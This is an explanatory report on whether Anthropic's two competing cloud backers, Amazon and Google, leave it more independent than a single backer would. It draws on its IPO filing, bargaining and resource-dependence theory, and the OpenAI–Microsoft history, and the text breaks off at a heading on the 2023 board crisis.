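# Whether Two Rival Cloud Backers Leave Anthropic More Independent Than One Would

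## Anthropic, its two cloud backers and the two views of its independence

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. It began selling its models in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the company's accounts, reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

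Anthropic rents most of its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models) from other companies. Two of the largest suppliers are Amazon, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Google, through Google Cloud. Both are hyperscalers, companies that operate cloud data centres on the largest scale, and both have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. In this report, a backer is a company that both invests in an AI laboratory and supplies its compute. Most laboratories that rely on a backer have one main backer, but Anthropic has two, which compete with each other and with Anthropic. Observers disagree about whether having two backers leaves Anthropic more independent than having one would.

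### Four roles

Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and rent it chips of their own design, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, they come to about $27.5 billion a year, roughly six times what Anthropic earned in 2025.

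Both companies also resell Claude. Businesses can buy it through their Amazon or Google cloud accounts, and the cloud company bills them and keeps a fee. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's. Google also sells a competing family of models, Gemini, to many of the same corporate buyers, and Amazon sells its own, Nova.

Amazon's four roles give it conflicting interests. When a company picks Claude over Nova on Amazon's cloud, Amazon loses a sale of its own model, but it collects a reseller's fee and rent on any of its chips that run Claude. It also owns part of Anthropic. Whether Amazon gains or loses on balance depends on margins that outsiders cannot see, and the answer may change from year to year. Microsoft has the same four roles, but its investment, a $5 billion commitment made in late 2025, is much smaller.

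### The investments, 2022 to 2026

Google invested first, taking a stake of about $300 million in late 2022 that became public the following February. Amazon followed in 2023. By early 2026 it had invested around $8 billion in instalments, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon held its position partly as non-voting preferred stock and partly as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic also named AWS its main cloud provider in 2023 and its main training partner in 2024, so for a time Amazon looked like the senior backer.

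Both backers made much larger commitments in April 2026. Amazon invested another $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic pledged to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services across ten years. Google committed up to $40 billion, paying $10 billion immediately and making the other $30 billion conditional on milestones. By October Amazon's total was $18 billion, the figure listed in its quarterly report, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) noted. Google had invested about $23 billion by the time of the share offering.

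When Anthropic went public, Google bought about $10 billion of new stock in a concurrent private sale, at the public price of $83 a share. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that the purchase counted toward money Google had already promised, and cut the conditional financing still available from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic got the cash sooner and no longer had to meet conditions for it. Amazon bought nothing in the private sale, though some of its notes converted into shares when the company went public.

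Google has paid about $33 billion for a slightly smaller stake than Amazon got for $18 billion. Much of the difference comes from timing, since Google put in most of its money after Anthropic's valuation had begun to climb from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later.

### Shares without votes

After the offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google held 13.4 percent, according to the final prospectus, the disclosure document a company must publish when it sells shares. Anthropic first filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, then amended it and issued the final version in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives slightly higher figures because it uses projections from an amended draft, which assumed a price of $74 a share. At $83 a share, Amazon's holding was worth about $161 billion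 and Google's about $147 billion.

All of these shares are Class N, Anthropic's non-voting stock. A Class N share carries the same claim on profits as the Class A shares that the public bought, but it has no vote except where the law requires one. It generally becomes a voting share only when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google therefore cannot gain votes by keeping their shares.

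Neither Amazon nor Google can elect a director by voting its shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors through a special class of stock. Existing trustees appoint new ones, so the backers have no vote in choosing them. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, in which a single Class F share, owned by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes and the Class A shares carry the remaining 49.9 percent. The trust and the founders may still dispute who has final authority, but that dispute would be among insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

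### What independence means here

For this dispute, Anthropic's independence means its ability to make decisions that a backer opposes and withstand the consequences. A backer can make those consequences worse without casting a vote.

If Anthropic planned to cut Claude's price far enough to draw large customers away from Gemini, an investor with formal control could block the cut by outvoting it or replacing the directors who approved it. Google has no such control, and Anthropic's share structure rules it out about as firmly as a charter can.

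Leverage is a separate matter. It is the ability to change another company's decisions by threatening to withhold something it needs, and it comes from contracts and scarcity. Google, for example, could let the price cut go ahead and then offer less capacity, or worse terms, the next time Anthropic asked for chips. Some leverage is already written into the financing documents, which tie part of Google's money to revenue targets, as Rijo showed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Zinner notes that contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that the existence of those rights does not show that any supplier has used them as pressure.

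The value of the leverage depends on Anthropic's outside option and its switching cost, neither of which appears in a shareholder register. The outside option is the best deal Anthropic could get elsewhere if the present one broke down. The switching cost is the money, time and lost performance involved in moving work to another supplier.

Self-censorship is even harder to observe. Anthropic's managers might never propose the price cut because they expect Google to dislike it and they have to negotiate a chip order with Google next month. This restraint would involve no vote or threat, and possibly leave no memo. It could happen even if Google would not have minded, since managers act on the reaction they expect. A charter that denies Google a vote does not change that expectation.

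The backers' lack of votes therefore settles only one of the three questions, though it has some bearing on the other two. A backer that could replace the board would have little need to bargain, and directors who answered to a backer would have more reason to be timid. But a company can have full formal control over its own decisions and still depend on a supplier too heavily to risk displeasing it.

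Apart from votes, the size of their stakes gives Amazon and Google a reason for restraint. If a dispute wiped $100 billion off Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose about $14.6 billion on its shares and Google about $13.4 billion. This is only a partial restraint, because Google would bear less than a seventh of Anthropic's loss while keeping all of whatever Gemini gained. A large shareholder that competes with the company has less to lose from harming it than one that does not.

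### Two backers as a check on each other

One reading of these facts, the mutual-check view, is that the backers' rivalry makes them restrain each other. In its strongest form, the argument is that a threat to withhold compute works only on a customer with no other supplier. Anthropic already uses both companies' chips, so it could move work between them by changing how much it runs on each, whereas a laboratory that had built everything for one supplier would have to start again. If Amazon made a demand that Anthropic found intolerable, Google would have a strong commercial reason to take the business, and Amazon knows it. A backer that drove Anthropic to its rival would also damage its own investment and strengthen a competitor in cloud computing.

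Rolfes, answering questions in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, comes close to the mutual-check view. He argues that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI laboratory because it has deliberately spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. He was discussing the risk that new data centres arrive late, whereas the mutual-check view also requires this spread to protect Anthropic when a supplier is unwilling. This is plausible, but deliberate pressure from a backer is different from a delay at one site. Rolfes also cautions that capacity under contract does not necessarily have power, permits and working machines, which applies in both cases.

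Anthropic also presented distribution through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as a sales advantage in a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained in September, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report. The clouds' sales networks reach customers they already serve, and Anthropic believes that no single organisation could easily match that breadth. But a company can reach many customers and still have little freedom, so this advantage supports the mutual-check view only if customers who lost access to Claude on one cloud would follow it to another.

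### Two backers as two dependencies

The opposing view, the double-dependence view, is that Anthropic now has a second powerful rival it must avoid offending. The best argument for this view is that Anthropic may need all the capacity that both Amazon and Google can provide. Two suppliers protect a customer when either could do the whole job. If Anthropic needs both, losing either would hurt badly, because the other would not have enough spare capacity to fill the gap. Each backer would then have nearly as much leverage over its own portion as a sole supplier would.

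The minimum commitments make this worse. A customer that leaves a supplier may still owe it money for years while also paying the replacement. An important separate question is how far the contracts would excuse Anthropic if the supplier were at fault.

Anthropic's two cloud backers compete with each other, but both sell AI models and earn fees on Claude, so their interests sometimes align. For example, neither would welcome a decision by Anthropic to steer customers from cloud marketplaces to buying direct. On such a question, Anthropic could not play one backer off against the other, even if the two did not coordinate.

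Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases. It owes much of this regardless of use, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave at little or no notice. Kahn concludes that this mismatch could badly strain the company's finances if business conditions change. If demand fell, Anthropic could owe money it struggled to pay, even to a backer with no hostile intent. A company with fixed bills and uncertain income would also struggle to refuse a supplier's request, so his figures bear on independence as well as solvency. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, has criticised the stakes for creating conflicts of interest.

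The two views agree on who owns Anthropic's shares and what its contracts say. They disagree about whether one backer could and would replace what the other withheld, and about how often the two would want different things from Anthropic. The answers may vary by decision. Anthropic might be well protected in a dispute over chip prices, where Amazon and Google are bidding against each other, but poorly protected in one over direct sales.

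### Reading the prospectus

Supporters of the double-dependence view can cite Anthropic's final prospectus, which describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Among other harms, Anthropic warns that cloud providers could put their own compute needs first, or those of other customers, including rival laboratories in which they have invested. It also warns that they could learn things about its operations that help their competing products.

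These passages are risk factors, a standard part of any prospectus, though they sound like admissions. Buyers of newly issued shares in the United States can sue over a registration statement that misstates or omits an important fact, so a company's lawyers have good reason to name every serious harm they can foresee, in broad terms, including harms that nobody has yet suffered. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied the habit with a mock risk factor on the collapse of civilisation. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, calls such documents mostly repetitious boilerplate, but adds that the important parts still matter.

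The warning about conflicts is good evidence that the harm is possible and that Anthropic's lawyers thought it serious enough to mention, but it doesn't show that Amazon or Google has ever withheld chips to get its way. The praise for cloud distribution also calls for some skepticism, since Anthropic wrote it in a document meant to sell shares.

Legal liability makes risk factors at least somewhat informative. American courts have found companies' warnings misleading when they described a harm as merely possible after it had already happened. If a backer had put serious pressure on Anthropic before November 2026, a purely hypothetical warning would have created a legal risk. This risk makes a large, undisclosed incident somewhat less likely. It does not rule out smaller incidents that Anthropic judged too minor to report, and it has almost no bearing on self-censorship, which may involve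 no incident to disclose.

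## What theory predicts when a company has one powerful backer or two

Sociologists and economists have long studied companies that rely on powerful partners. Their theories narrow the dispute between the mutual-check and double-dependence views to a few facts about capacity, costs and motives, but do not settle it.

### Power as the other side of dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Emerson objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. Someone may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so Emerson treated power as a feature of a relationship. He defined A's dependence on B as rising with how much A wants what B can provide and falling with how easily A can get it elsewhere, including the cost of doing so. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and Emerson sets this equal to A's dependence on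 B.

By this measure, Amazon's hold on Anthropic depends on how badly Anthropic needs Amazon's chips and what it would pay to replace them, so Amazon's size is a poor guide. Anthropic has some power in return, since Amazon wants the rent Anthropic pays, its own fees as a reseller and a rising share price. Emerson thought that when two parties depend on each other equally, each still has power over the other, and the more they need each other, the larger the concessions each can force.

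Power in this sense exists whether or not anyone uses it. It becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse, so a long quiet period between Anthropic and a backer could mean the backer has strong leverage or none. Emerson also described "cost reduction," in which the weaker party changes its own values until complying is no longer painful. Managers at Anthropic might, for example, persuade themselves that a plan Google would dislike was never a good plan. This resembles the self-censorship described earlier, and it leaves Anthropic just as dependent on Google.

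In Emerson's scheme, a weaker party can change the relationship itself in four ways. It can want less of what the stronger party controls, find another source of it, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party runs out of alternatives. Taking on a second backer is a way of finding another source. Emerson gives the example of two children who are each other's only playmates. When a third child moves in and befriends one of them, the befriended child needs the original playmate less and gradually gets his way more often.

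A company with two rival backers loses its advantage if they start cooperating, and it is worse off still if they deal with it as a pair. Amazon and Google also have other customers for their chips, so Anthropic is not the only one of the three with options.

Emerson reported two experiments in support of the theory. One finding was that people conformed less to a group when other groups accepted them. This is consistent with the mutual-check view, but small groups of people are very different from companies with contracts worth over $100 billion.

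### From people to organisations

Pfeffer and Salancik developed resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), which explains how outside parties constrain an organisation through the resources it needs. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, dependence on a supplier rests on how important the resource is, how concentrated control over it is, and how much discretion the supplier has in allocating it.

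A second backer changes only how concentrated Anthropic's supply of compute is. Anthropic needs compute just as much with two suppliers as with one, and each supplier's discretion depends on its contract. But concentration matters a great deal because it determines how much Anthropic would lose if it refused a supplier's demands and the supplier left. If Amazon were the only source of some capacity, Anthropic would lose everything that capacity earned. If Google could supply a replacement worth 90 percent as much, Anthropic would lose the remaining 10 percent, and Amazon could extract only small concessions by threatening to leave.

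An organisation with several providers can use its obligations to one as an excuse to refuse another. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II*, a set of lecture notes, lists this among the usual tactics, along with playing providers off against each other and dealing with their demands in sequence. Anthropic could tell Google that it cannot give TPUs priority because of what it has promised Amazon. But the excuse works only when the demands conflict, and an organisation needs such tactics only because it has several parties to placate. All of this is consistent with the double-dependence view.

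A more serious weakness of the theory is that it predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. Emerson left open how need and availability combine to produce dependence, calling it an empirical question. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) takes up Pfeffer's worry, voiced ten years earlier, that resource dependence had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". Nobody can use the theory to calculate whether a rival with a little spare capacity cuts a backer's leverage by half or by a twentieth. Economists' bargaining models do produce such estimates, but they require much stronger assumptions.

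### Hold-up

Customers often have to spend money adapting to a supplier's technology before they can use it. A laboratory that rewrites its training software for Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, cannot get that money back by leaving. Once a customer has spent the money, the supplier can demand more than it could have before, which economists call hold-up.

Suppose running a workload is worth 100 to a laboratory and costs a supplier 40, and the laboratory must first spend 20 adapting its software. If they agree on a price beforehand and split the total gain of 40 equally, the price is 60 and each ends up with 20. If they set the price after the software is ready, the laboratory can't recover its 20, so the gain left to divide is 60. An equal split then raises the price to 70, which shifts 10 from the laboratory to the supplier, leaving the laboratory with 10 and the supplier with 30.

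A laboratory that expects this may refuse to adapt its software. In the example, it would refuse if the work cost more than 30, even though the two companies together would profit if it cost less than 60.

Long contracts help because they fix prices before the customer commits. But no contract covers everything a growing laboratory will want over ten years, such as extra capacity at short notice or early access to future chips, and the supplier can press its advantage each time such a need arises. A second supplier gives protection here too, provided the laboratory keeps its software working on both kinds of chip. That takes engineering time every month, even when neither supplier is pressing its advantage.

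Suppliers also face hold-up. If a hyperscaler builds data centres for one customer, that customer could ask for a discount after they are built. Minimum commitments guard against this, so the roughly $231 billion that Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon partly protects the backers from Anthropic.

### When a rival's offer changes the price

With the software already adapted, the same workload is worth 100 to the laboratory and costs the supplier 40. That leaves 60 to divide, so an equal split gives a price of 70.

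The equal split has some support in theory. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models two parties who take turns making offers and want to settle, either because they lose by waiting or because the talks might collapse. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches John Nash's bargaining solution, which gives two evenly matched parties half the money each. A less patient party gets less. A laboratory that loses value from delay twice as fast as its supplier would get a third of the 60 instead of half, and the price would rise to 80. A company with customers waiting for capacity may well be the less patient party.

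Suppose a rival supplier offers to run the workload for 55. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out a rule, which it credits to Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, that an outside option such as this offer changes the deal only if taking it would leave its holder better off than the ordinary split. Otherwise the other side can ignore the threat to leave. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) calls this the Outside Option Principle.

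Suppose the laboratory pays its present supplier 70 and a rival offers 55. If switching costs 10, the rival's offer comes to 65 in total, so the present supplier has to cut its price to 65 to keep the business. If switching costs 20, the total is 75, so the laboratory would rather stay at 70 and the price does not change. The price also stays at 70 if the rival has no spare capacity, however low its list price.

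| Situation | Laboratory's gain if it leaves | Price if it stays | Laboratory's gain if it stays | Cost to it of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, or a rival with no spare capacity | 0 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Rival offers 55, switching cost 20 | 25 | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| Rival offers 55, switching cost 10 | 35 | 65 | 35 | 0 |

The last column matters most for independence. The laboratory pays the same price in the first two rows, so comparing invoices would not reveal the rival's effect. But breaking with the supplier costs the laboratory 30 if it has no alternative and only 5 if it has an expensive one. An outside option too poor to lower the price can therefore still make it easier to refuse the supplier's demands. If the supplier demanded that the laboratory drop a product, a laboratory with no alternative would refuse only if the product was worth more than 30, while one with the expensive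 alternative would refuse if it was worth more than 5.

The supplier's threat to leave must also be believable. Leaving would cost it the 30 it earns from the laboratory, and Binmore and his co-authors treat a threat as empty unless the party making it would gain by carrying it out. If chips are scarce and another customer would pay 80 for them, the supplier gives up nothing by leaving. It will then accept no less than 80 from the laboratory, and it can refuse to serve a laboratory that displeases it. A shortage of compute therefore weakens the laboratory both by filling the rival's data centres and by giving the present supplier other customers.

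Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the outside-option rule against the conventional method, which treats the outside option as the starting point and splits the remaining gain. With a switching cost of 20, the conventional method gives the laboratory its 25 plus half of the remaining 35, so the price is 57.5, far below 70. The outside-option rule performed well by comparison in the experiment.

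The conventional method still fits some disputes. If something beyond either side's control could end the talks, the laboratory might be forced to take its second-best alternative, so the calculation should include that alternative's value. What each side earns during the dispute also matters. Suppose the laboratory could run a stopgap service worth 10 on a second backer's chips while the first supplier's chips stood idle. Splitting the remaining 50 would lower the price to 65, even if the second backer could never take over the whole job.

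Small changes in procedure can also upset the result. In the version behind the rule, a party must hear an offer before it can leave, so the other side always gets a last chance to save the deal. Shaked found that when a party can leave right after having its own offer rejected, as in a quick telephone market, several outcomes become possible, including some in which a "final offer" is believable. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) describes a setting in which an outside option leaves a party worse off. The figures in the table are therefore best read as illustrating what the price depends on, not as forecasting what Anthropic pays.

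### Two backers influencing one company

In the price example, one supplier makes a demand while another waits to take its place. But Amazon and Google can both try to influence the same decision at once. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses situations like this, in which several parties (the principals) separately offer rewards to one decision-maker (the agent). The principals can observe only the results of the agent's actions, and they base their rewards on those results. The agent considers only the total reward on offer when it chooses what to do.

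Suppose that steering customers from cloud marketplaces to direct sales, as in the earlier case, would gain a laboratory 15, and that each of its two backers would give up to 10, perhaps in cheaper chips, to prevent it. If the laboratory had only one of these backers, it would go ahead, because 10 is less than 15. With both, the backers' separate offers can total 15 and prevent the change, even if the two never speak to each other.

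The opposite happens when the backers disagree. If each would give 10 to have a workload run on its own chips, the offers cancel out. The laboratory can then choose the chips it thinks are better and be paid for choosing them.

Bernheim and Whinston proved that whatever action the principals bring about, they do so at the lowest possible total cost. In the marketplace example, the backers would pay 15 between them, not 20. The theory puts almost no limits on how they would split the bill, and each would prefer the other to pay. If each expects the other to contribute nothing, neither has reason to pay, and the laboratory goes ahead after all. So two backers with a common interest can push harder than one, but they may fail to do so.

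Two of the model's assumptions fit Anthropic badly. Bernheim and Whinston set aside cases in which the principals have no right to impose terms and must bargain with the agent, as campaign donors and, for most purposes, cloud backers do. They also assume that any one principal can make the agent withdraw entirely. For Anthropic that would mean either backer could shut it down alone, and the two views disagree about whether anything like this is true. Bernheim and Whinston say their results would hold without this second assumption.

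The two backers could also cooperate openly. Emerson distinguished two parties who merely have each other as alternatives from two who act as one toward a third. Competition law forbids many agreements to act together between companies in the same industry, which is one reason this section gives more attention to backers who do not coordinate.

### What a stake without votes does to incentives

So far this section has treated the backers as suppliers that own no shares in their customer. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) accounts for shares by separating a shareholder's financial interest, its claim on profits, from its control over decisions. A shareholder with a financial interest but no control has what the paper calls a silent financial interest, and Class N stock gives Amazon and Google something very close to that.

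Because Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic, it loses about 15 cents for every dollar of profit Anthropic loses. If Amazon raises the price of its chips and Anthropic pays a dollar more, Amazon collects the dollar and comes out about 85 cents ahead. If Amazon harms Anthropic without collecting the money directly, for instance by giving Claude a worse position in its marketplace, it comes out ahead only if it gains more than about 15 cents for every dollar Anthropic loses. For Google the threshold is about 13 cents.

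These thresholds are low, and they are lower with two backers than they would be with one. A single backer holding both stakes would own 28 percent of Anthropic and lose 28 cents on each dollar it took from the company. Dividing the shares between two companies roughly halves the restraint on each. The split partly makes up for this by giving each backer a reason to object to the other's conduct, since Amazon loses 15 cents on every dollar that Google extracts. That motive is weak on its own, and the profit Amazon could make by taking over the disputed workload is probably a much stronger one.

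Salop and O'Brien were mainly concerned with competition. A company that owns part of a rival has less reason to take its customers, because the company bears some of the rival's lost profit. Google's shares in Anthropic might therefore lead it to compete slightly less hard with Claude, which would help Anthropic more than its customers. A critic named Dubrow argued that practical complications shrink or remove this effect, and Salop and O'Brien (2001) defended their analysis in *The Competitive Effects of Passive Minority Equity Interests*.

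Such effects have been harder to measure than to derive from theory. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien and Waehrer, 2018) reviewed research claiming that competition suffers when the same investment funds own small stakes in rival companies, and concluded that the evidence did not yet establish this. Such a fund is a different kind of owner from a hyperscaler with shares in its own customer, but the 15 cents still describes only an incentive and does not measure how Amazon behaves.

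### Young companies with corporate investors

Researchers have asked why small technology companies accept investment from large ones. Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008), in *Swimming with Sharks*, followed 701 American start-ups in five industries, from biotechnology to software, through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. The "sharks" are corporate investors, which can offer money and factories but may also want the start-up's technology for themselves. The start-ups could usually turn instead to venture capital firms, whose interests were closer to their own.

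Start-ups took corporate money when they needed a lot of it and when they could protect themselves. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in the size of a funding round raised the probability of a corporate investor by 10 percent, while the same increase in the need for manufacturing resources raised it by 4 percent. Waiting until a later round, when the technology was more mature and harder to take, raised it by 4 percent, and working in an industry where trade secrets gave good protection raised it by 2 percent. Strong patents made no significant difference. These results suggest that founders understood the danger of losing their technology and chose when to take the money, rather than simply submitting to large companies.

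Katila and colleagues also interviewed founders and investors. One corporate investor said his firm welcomed another corporation into a deal so that the start-up would not look like his firm's vehicle, and that founders found this reassuring. His account fits the mutual-check view, though he was trying to win deals. A founder, by contrast, advised against making corporations the main investors early on, because too many people would then be steering the company.

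Corporate investors joined about one round in five, and a quarter of those rounds had more than one. The study found that much the same factors predicted whether corporate investors joined and how many did. This complicates any comparison between start-ups with one corporate investor and those with several. If companies with large needs and good defences attract more corporate investors, they may also be more independent afterwards for reasons unrelated to the number of investors. A fair test would have to compare companies that were similarly strong before the investment.

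The study was not designed as that test, since it tracked whether a start-up accepted corporate money but not whether the start-up could later defy the investor. It measured the need for factories and the strength of legal protection for whole industries, not individual companies, so it could miss large differences between companies in the same industry. The average round in the study raised about $4 million, while Google committed $40 billion to Anthropic, ten thousand times as much. Anthropic also needs compute from its backers more than anything else, and a venture capital firm could not have supplied it.

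Later work examined social defences, the protection a company gets from its other relationships, such as ties to well-connected investors. Battistini (2015), in *Social defences technology ventures and funding partners*, summarises a study by Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger which found that these defences can take the place of secrecy or good timing when those are weak. Battistini concludes that founders should build a varied set of relationships. Two hyperscalers with the same four roles provide less variety than, for example, a hyperscaler and a pension fund. *Swimming with sharks in Europe* extended the research to European venture capital, examining how legal, timing and social defences affect ties between start-ups and corporate investors from their own industry.

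### When a second backer adds independence

A second backer makes Anthropic more independent of the first when the second has spare capacity, Anthropic can easily move work to it, the two backers want different things, and no outside party is pressuring both. Whether these conditions hold can vary from one decision to another.

The value of spare capacity depends on how soon Anthropic could use it and how much there is. Chips that Google could deliver in two years are little use to Anthropic if its customers would leave within a month. If Google could take a fifth of the work Anthropic runs at Amazon, Anthropic would move its most valuable work first and save more than a fifth of what it stood to lose. If Google's data centres were full, Anthropic would be in the position that the double-dependence view describes.

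How low the switching cost must be depends on what Anthropic wants from the rival's offer. In the worked example, the offer lowers the price only if the switching cost is below 15. But it reduces Anthropic's loss from a break with its supplier at any switching cost below 45, the point at which moving would use up the whole value of the workload. Running the same models on both TPUs and Trainium every day keeps the switching cost down, while large sums still owed to the old supplier raise it.

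The backers' interests are most clearly opposed over where Anthropic runs its work, since one gains the rent the other loses. Their interests are much closer on direct sales, as in the common agency example. When a question affects only one backer, the other may be indifferent, but Anthropic can still turn to it if it is willing to sell the capacity. When both backers would pay to prevent a decision, having two can leave Anthropic with less freedom than having one.

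Outside pressure can lead even rival backers to cut Anthropic off at the same time. A government that buys from both companies, or regulates both, could ask each to stop serving Anthropic, and neither would gain the other's lost business by refusing. Suppose each backer has a one in ten chance of cutting Anthropic off in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, both will do it in the same year about once a century. If the only cause is a government order to both, they will do it about once a decade, as often as a single backer would.

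## OpenAI and Microsoft: a laboratory with one main backer

From July 2019 until January 2025, OpenAI relied on one main backer, Microsoft, which had the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing and was also its largest investor and a seller of its models. OpenAI then quickly added other suppliers, so its history offers evidence on how a laboratory fares with one backer or several.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about this history because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission, and later accused Microsoft of helping. The case made private emails, text messages and contract terms public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle the substance of his claims. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support his case,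 and they probably make Microsoft look more powerful than the full record would. The judge's summary of the background, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* from January 2026, is more reliable because neither side disputed most of the facts in it.

### Free to leave, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Amazon was a donor and soon became its cloud supplier. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, found a Microsoft slide deck that described Amazon's terms as $50 million of computing for $10 million. As that contract neared its end in 2016, OpenAI's Sam Altman negotiated a donation of $50 million of computing over three years from Microsoft, and OpenAI moved to Microsoft's cloud. Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about terms, especially marketing commitments, and that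 its technology wasn't that good. A year later, OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud managers thought the project far too expensive, so OpenAI took it to Google.

In these years OpenAI's behavior fit the mutual-check view. It rejected one supplier's terms and went to a second, and when the second refused, it found a third. But the sums were tiny by later standards, and suppliers have little reason to commit to a customer that can leave at any time. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated his company like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips. He also worried that OpenAI might storm off to Amazon and disparage Microsoft as it left.

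### The 2019 bargain

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary in exchange for up to $20 billion of the subsidiary's profits. It also agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. According to FindLaw, Microsoft became the exclusive cloud supplier to both the subsidiary and the non-profit. It also received an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source.

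The exclusive contract barred OpenAI from using another company's cloud without Microsoft's agreement, even if Amazon had offered idle servers at half the price. Both sides wanted more from the deal than the profit share. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from its spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Fortune (2025) explained that the investors had no votes on management decisions and that the non-profit's board kept ultimate control. In this respect, Microsoft's position was about the same as Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. But Microsoft also had a veto over some decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed the investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited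 partners, weighted by how much each had invested. GeekWire reports that Microsoft had put in 85 percent, so it could block any of these decisions alone, though it could not use this right to make OpenAI do anything.

### Bigger cheques and quiet accommodation, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, in 2020. It invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with returns capped at $12 billion, and $10 billion in January 2023, with returns capped at $60 billion. The $60 billion cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Together with the cap on Microsoft's earlier investment, these add up to $92 billion, the figure that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the board in January 2023 as the projected return on $13 billion. In both rounds Microsoft promised more supercomputing capacity and received wider rights to OpenAI's technology.

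The documents from these years contain few demands from Microsoft and several attempts by OpenAI to please it. In February 2021, during negotiations over the second investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was happy to change the draft terms significantly. In January 2023, Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman answered and asked whether Nadella preferred a particular date. Nadella replied that sooner was better. The paid version came out on 1 February, though Altman was already planning a launch around then.

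A case from 2022 comes closer to leverage. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. She said Altman had told employees that Microsoft's Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before they would justify the next investment. OpenAI then hired more salespeople and expanded its corporate business. Murati was relaying Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said, and a young company has its own reasons to want revenue. Still, Microsoft, which had no vote, appears to have set OpenAI's main goal for the year by tying it to money OpenAI needed.

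Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it left its own AI teams short of chips. He called the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. In April 2022, he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to how Microsoft, once a software supplier to IBM, outgrew its much larger partner in the 1980s. To protect itself, Microsoft insisted on access to the partnership's technology. Nadella told the court that this gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to Redmondmag (2026).

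### The board crisis of November 2023

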